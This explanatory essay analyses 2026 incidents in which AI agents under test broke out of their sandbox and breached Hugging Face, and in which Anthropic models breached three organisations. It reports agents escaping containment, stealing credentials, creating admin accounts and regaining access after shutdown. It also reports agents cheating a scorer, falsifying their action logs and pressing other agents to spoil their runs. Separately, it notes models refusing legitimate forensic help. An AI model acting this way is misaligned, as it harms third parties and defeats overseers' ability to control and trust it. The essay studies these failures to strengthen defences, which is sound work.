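Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. In a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company called the entire intrusion an attempt to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating but suggest a slightly different motive. They think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the right answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer reached in the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI did not use a scorer that checked the record, so the agents could have handed in their calculated answers and received full marks.

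Neither account suggests that the agents wanted lasting power. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the attackers ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates its effect. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, and joined it anyway.

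### What limited the harm

The agents stole credentials, read an internal database and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to contain cybersecurity challenges and solutions. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models and software.

Some defences held and others failed. The table combines OpenAI's report with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, which summarises Hugging Face's timeline.

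| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sealed test environment | Agents reached the internet in May and again in July, after the repair |
| OpenAI's alarms | They went off on 27 June and 5 July, but testing continued the first time and resumed within days the second |
| Hugging Face's alarms | They detected the attack but did not mark it as critical, so nobody called the on-call team at once |
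| Separation between groups of servers | One stolen credential opened several groups |
| Address limits on the main production database | Two attempts to get in failed |
| Controls on running proposed code changes | They blocked an attempt to obtain more credentials |

The two barriers that held were ordinary security measures. The database accepted connections only from approved addresses, a rule that works whether the intruder is a person or an AI. The agents spread almost immediately between the groups of servers, where a single credential worked everywhere.

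The alarms on both sides detected something, but people did not respond quickly enough. At the speed OpenAI describes, a team that arrives within an hour finds a few compromised machines, but by the next day the attackers control several groups of servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs. Suppose each of three warnings, in May, June and July, had a 50 percent chance of making staff stop the tests for good. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one warning would work was 87.5 percent. They were probably not independent, because people who dismiss the first odd message as harmless are likely to dismiss the next one too.

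Luck helped too. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, though nobody seems to have intended this as a defence. By the time Hugging Face locked out the rest a day and a half later, activity had fallen sharply. Hugging Face was also lucky that the agents weren't trying to destroy data, because attackers with that goal and the same access could have done far more damage.

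### Containment and recovery

AI tools helped Hugging Face notice the attack by connecting several weak signals. To contain it, staff shut down the vulnerable dataset service, cut off the agents' access, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

Hugging Face's staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial AI models refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. This let them do in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before an emergency. This is a cheap form of redundancy, although attackers can download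 the same model.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried that the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July, an alarm at OpenAI led staff to agents that were attacking its own systems, and on 20 July they found the link to Hugging Face. So for about a week, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not switch off the agents, and OpenAI did not know that agents it could switch off were responsible. A plan for shutting down a rogue AI needs to give victims a fast way to reach whoever runs the machines.

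OpenAI also took nine days to find and shut down every known version of the model on its own computers. On 20 July, it stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut network connections. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used this family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI had full authority over the computers and saw no sign that the model was hiding. A government searching many companies' data centres for an AI that does hide would face a much harder task.

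A rogue AI might return after a shutdown, and something similar happened on a small scale on 19 July. Agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator access. Rebuilding a system is of limited use if people also restore what rogue agents left there.

### What the companies hardened

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, narrowed permissions and changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI put two independent layers of network isolation around its riskiest tests. It is also extending monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects teams to pause work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. It is building a system that ends a test if nobody responds, which would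 be the kind of circuit breaker Gruetzemacher recommends.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also estimates, from preliminary results, that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the planned fixes.

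### Anthropic's tests and a human reviewer

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calls it an "embarrassing cyber incident" on his weblog (Willison 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Claude Mythos 5 had put a malicious software package in a public library for programmers, and the package ran on 15 systems.

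A model in a badly configured test may treat a real company as one of its practice targets, so these breaches reveal even less about motives than the attack on Hugging Face. A popular package in a public library can reach thousands of computers within hours, so a total of only fifteen systems looks more like luck than defence. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Such pauses are prevention rather than resilience, and they protect people only until the work resumes.

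A human maintainer rejected malicious code in a set of 122 test runs by AISI, whose findings SmarterX mentions alongside the Hugging Face attack. A maintainer decides which changes go into a shared program, so this barrier works even if the code's author is much faster than any person.

One careful reviewer may not be enough, because an AI agent can keep submitting malicious code to many projects and needs only one of them to accept it. The July attack succeeded even though most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed accomplished nothing. Review is much stronger if the first person to reject malicious code can quickly warn reviewers at other projects and get the attacker's access revoked.

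### What nobody can conclude from these cases

None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have been a takeover attempt, and no system involved had a decisive strategic advantage. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's computers, and most of the attack ended when their processes did. The cases therefore support the claim that resilience limits harm from systems at this level, but they don't measure the conversion chance, because none involved a takeover attempt that would have succeeded totally.

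They also can't show what the agents would have done with more to gain. METR wants incident investigations to ask whether an agent would have gone further under other circumstances and whether a developer's fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder. The inquiry at OpenAI covered neither question. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though the model had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied but could not rule this out.

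People can study only the incidents they notice. A misaligned system that behaves well until it expects to win causes no incidents before then, so detected break-ins would come mostly from careless or impatient systems even if patient ones existed.

### Whether weaker systems act too early

Some people expect partial failures to come first and teach us how to avoid worse ones. One reason to expect this is Toby Ord's argument about models that are due for replacement and have little to lose.

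Something similar happened inside the test in July, when agents on the message board wanted to run experiments that could ruin the chance of passing for any agent that ran them. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiters" that looked for agents with little of their working budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Some recruiters told an agent that it had already spoiled its chance of a valid score and so had nothing to lose. Several agents agreed and broke their own runs. This fits the idea that systems take more risks when they have less to protect, though these agents risked a test score rather than deletion.

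Another episode makes it seem less certain that a misaligned model would make an early attempt. The agent that founded the board gave its notes to a newly started agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so that the newcomer could continue. Ord's argument depends on a model's successor having different goals. If a misaligned model expected its successor to share its goals, it could leave the attempt to the stronger system, and people might get no early failure to learn from. Companies might therefore learn more from early failures if successive models resembled one another less, though nobody would choose a training method for that reason alone.

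The break-ins should not change anyone's mind much about which view is right. Both the people who expect early attempts and the people who expect stronger systems to wait predicted rule-breaking by systems of this strength. Suppose someone gives each view a 50 percent chance and thinks that an incident like July's was 90 percent likely if the first is right and 70 percent likely if the second is right. The incident should raise their confidence in the first view to only about 56 percent.

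### Whether the lessons carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker AIs will still apply to stronger ones. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but must rely on them afterwards, when it has new options. Kraus questions whether the change between the two stages is that abrupt.

OpenAI's repair in early July closed the routes staff knew about, but agents found others within two days. Wijk and colleagues worked with data from a single fortnight, and the agents' methods kept changing even in that time. A lesson about fixing a particular flaw may be out of date by the next test. A more general lesson, such as not letting one stolen credential give access to everything, should last much longer.

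Monitoring an agent's reasoning is harder to judge. It would probably have worked in July, because the agents described their plans openly. At least 20 percent of the agents in the inquiry's records were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 percent managed to falsify small parts of it as an experiment. They seemed to want to fool the automated scorer, not people, and they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren’t necessarily logged?" A stronger system that had learned about such monitors from published reports would have a reason to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, so monitoring may not work against it.

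Barriers that don't depend on the AI's openness should hold up better against a superintelligence, but not perfectly. The address limits protected Hugging Face's main database, but the agents got past similar protection around the company's code by using stolen credentials to join its private network. A superintelligence might find a way around every such barrier, though each workaround takes time and may set off an alarm.

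The July attack also somewhat supports the idea of a sharp break. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Anyone who had tested one agent at a time would have underestimated the group. After an agent showed on 11 July that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20 to over 90 percent, although no model became more intelligent that day. But people survived this jump and could study it afterwards, as Kraus would expect, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about one that nobody survives.

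Learning also requires people to draw the right conclusion. As Yudkowsky and Soares feared, the response included calls for more AI. OpenAI's report recommends "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes", and Hugging Face wants to use AI in defence to keep pace. This is reasonable advice for a company under attack, and Hugging Face followed it with an existing model. On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the model most responsible for the attack, which does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of a rush to build better systems.

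The law may be slower to adapt. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US computer fraud law and compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the internet and led to a conviction. A commenter replies that intent would be harder to prove this time. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, who strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. If companies face no legal penalty for recklessness, they have less reason to pay for the precautions they learned from the July break-ins.

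Uncertain lessons can still be useful if people don't trust them too much. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the lessons of July carry over to a later takeover attempt, and that if they do, they make it 10 percent less likely to succeed. On average, they reduce the chance of success by 3 percent. But suppose that if they don't carry over, they reassure companies so much that the attempt becomes 5 percent more likely to succeed. There is a 70 percent chance of that, so the average increase is 3.5 percent, and people would have been slightly safer without the lessons.

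After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure it was supposed to leave alone. Running the test on each new model, both alone and in large groups, would show whether the July fixes still work. A good result would be weaker evidence if the model could recognise the test and had a reason to pass it.
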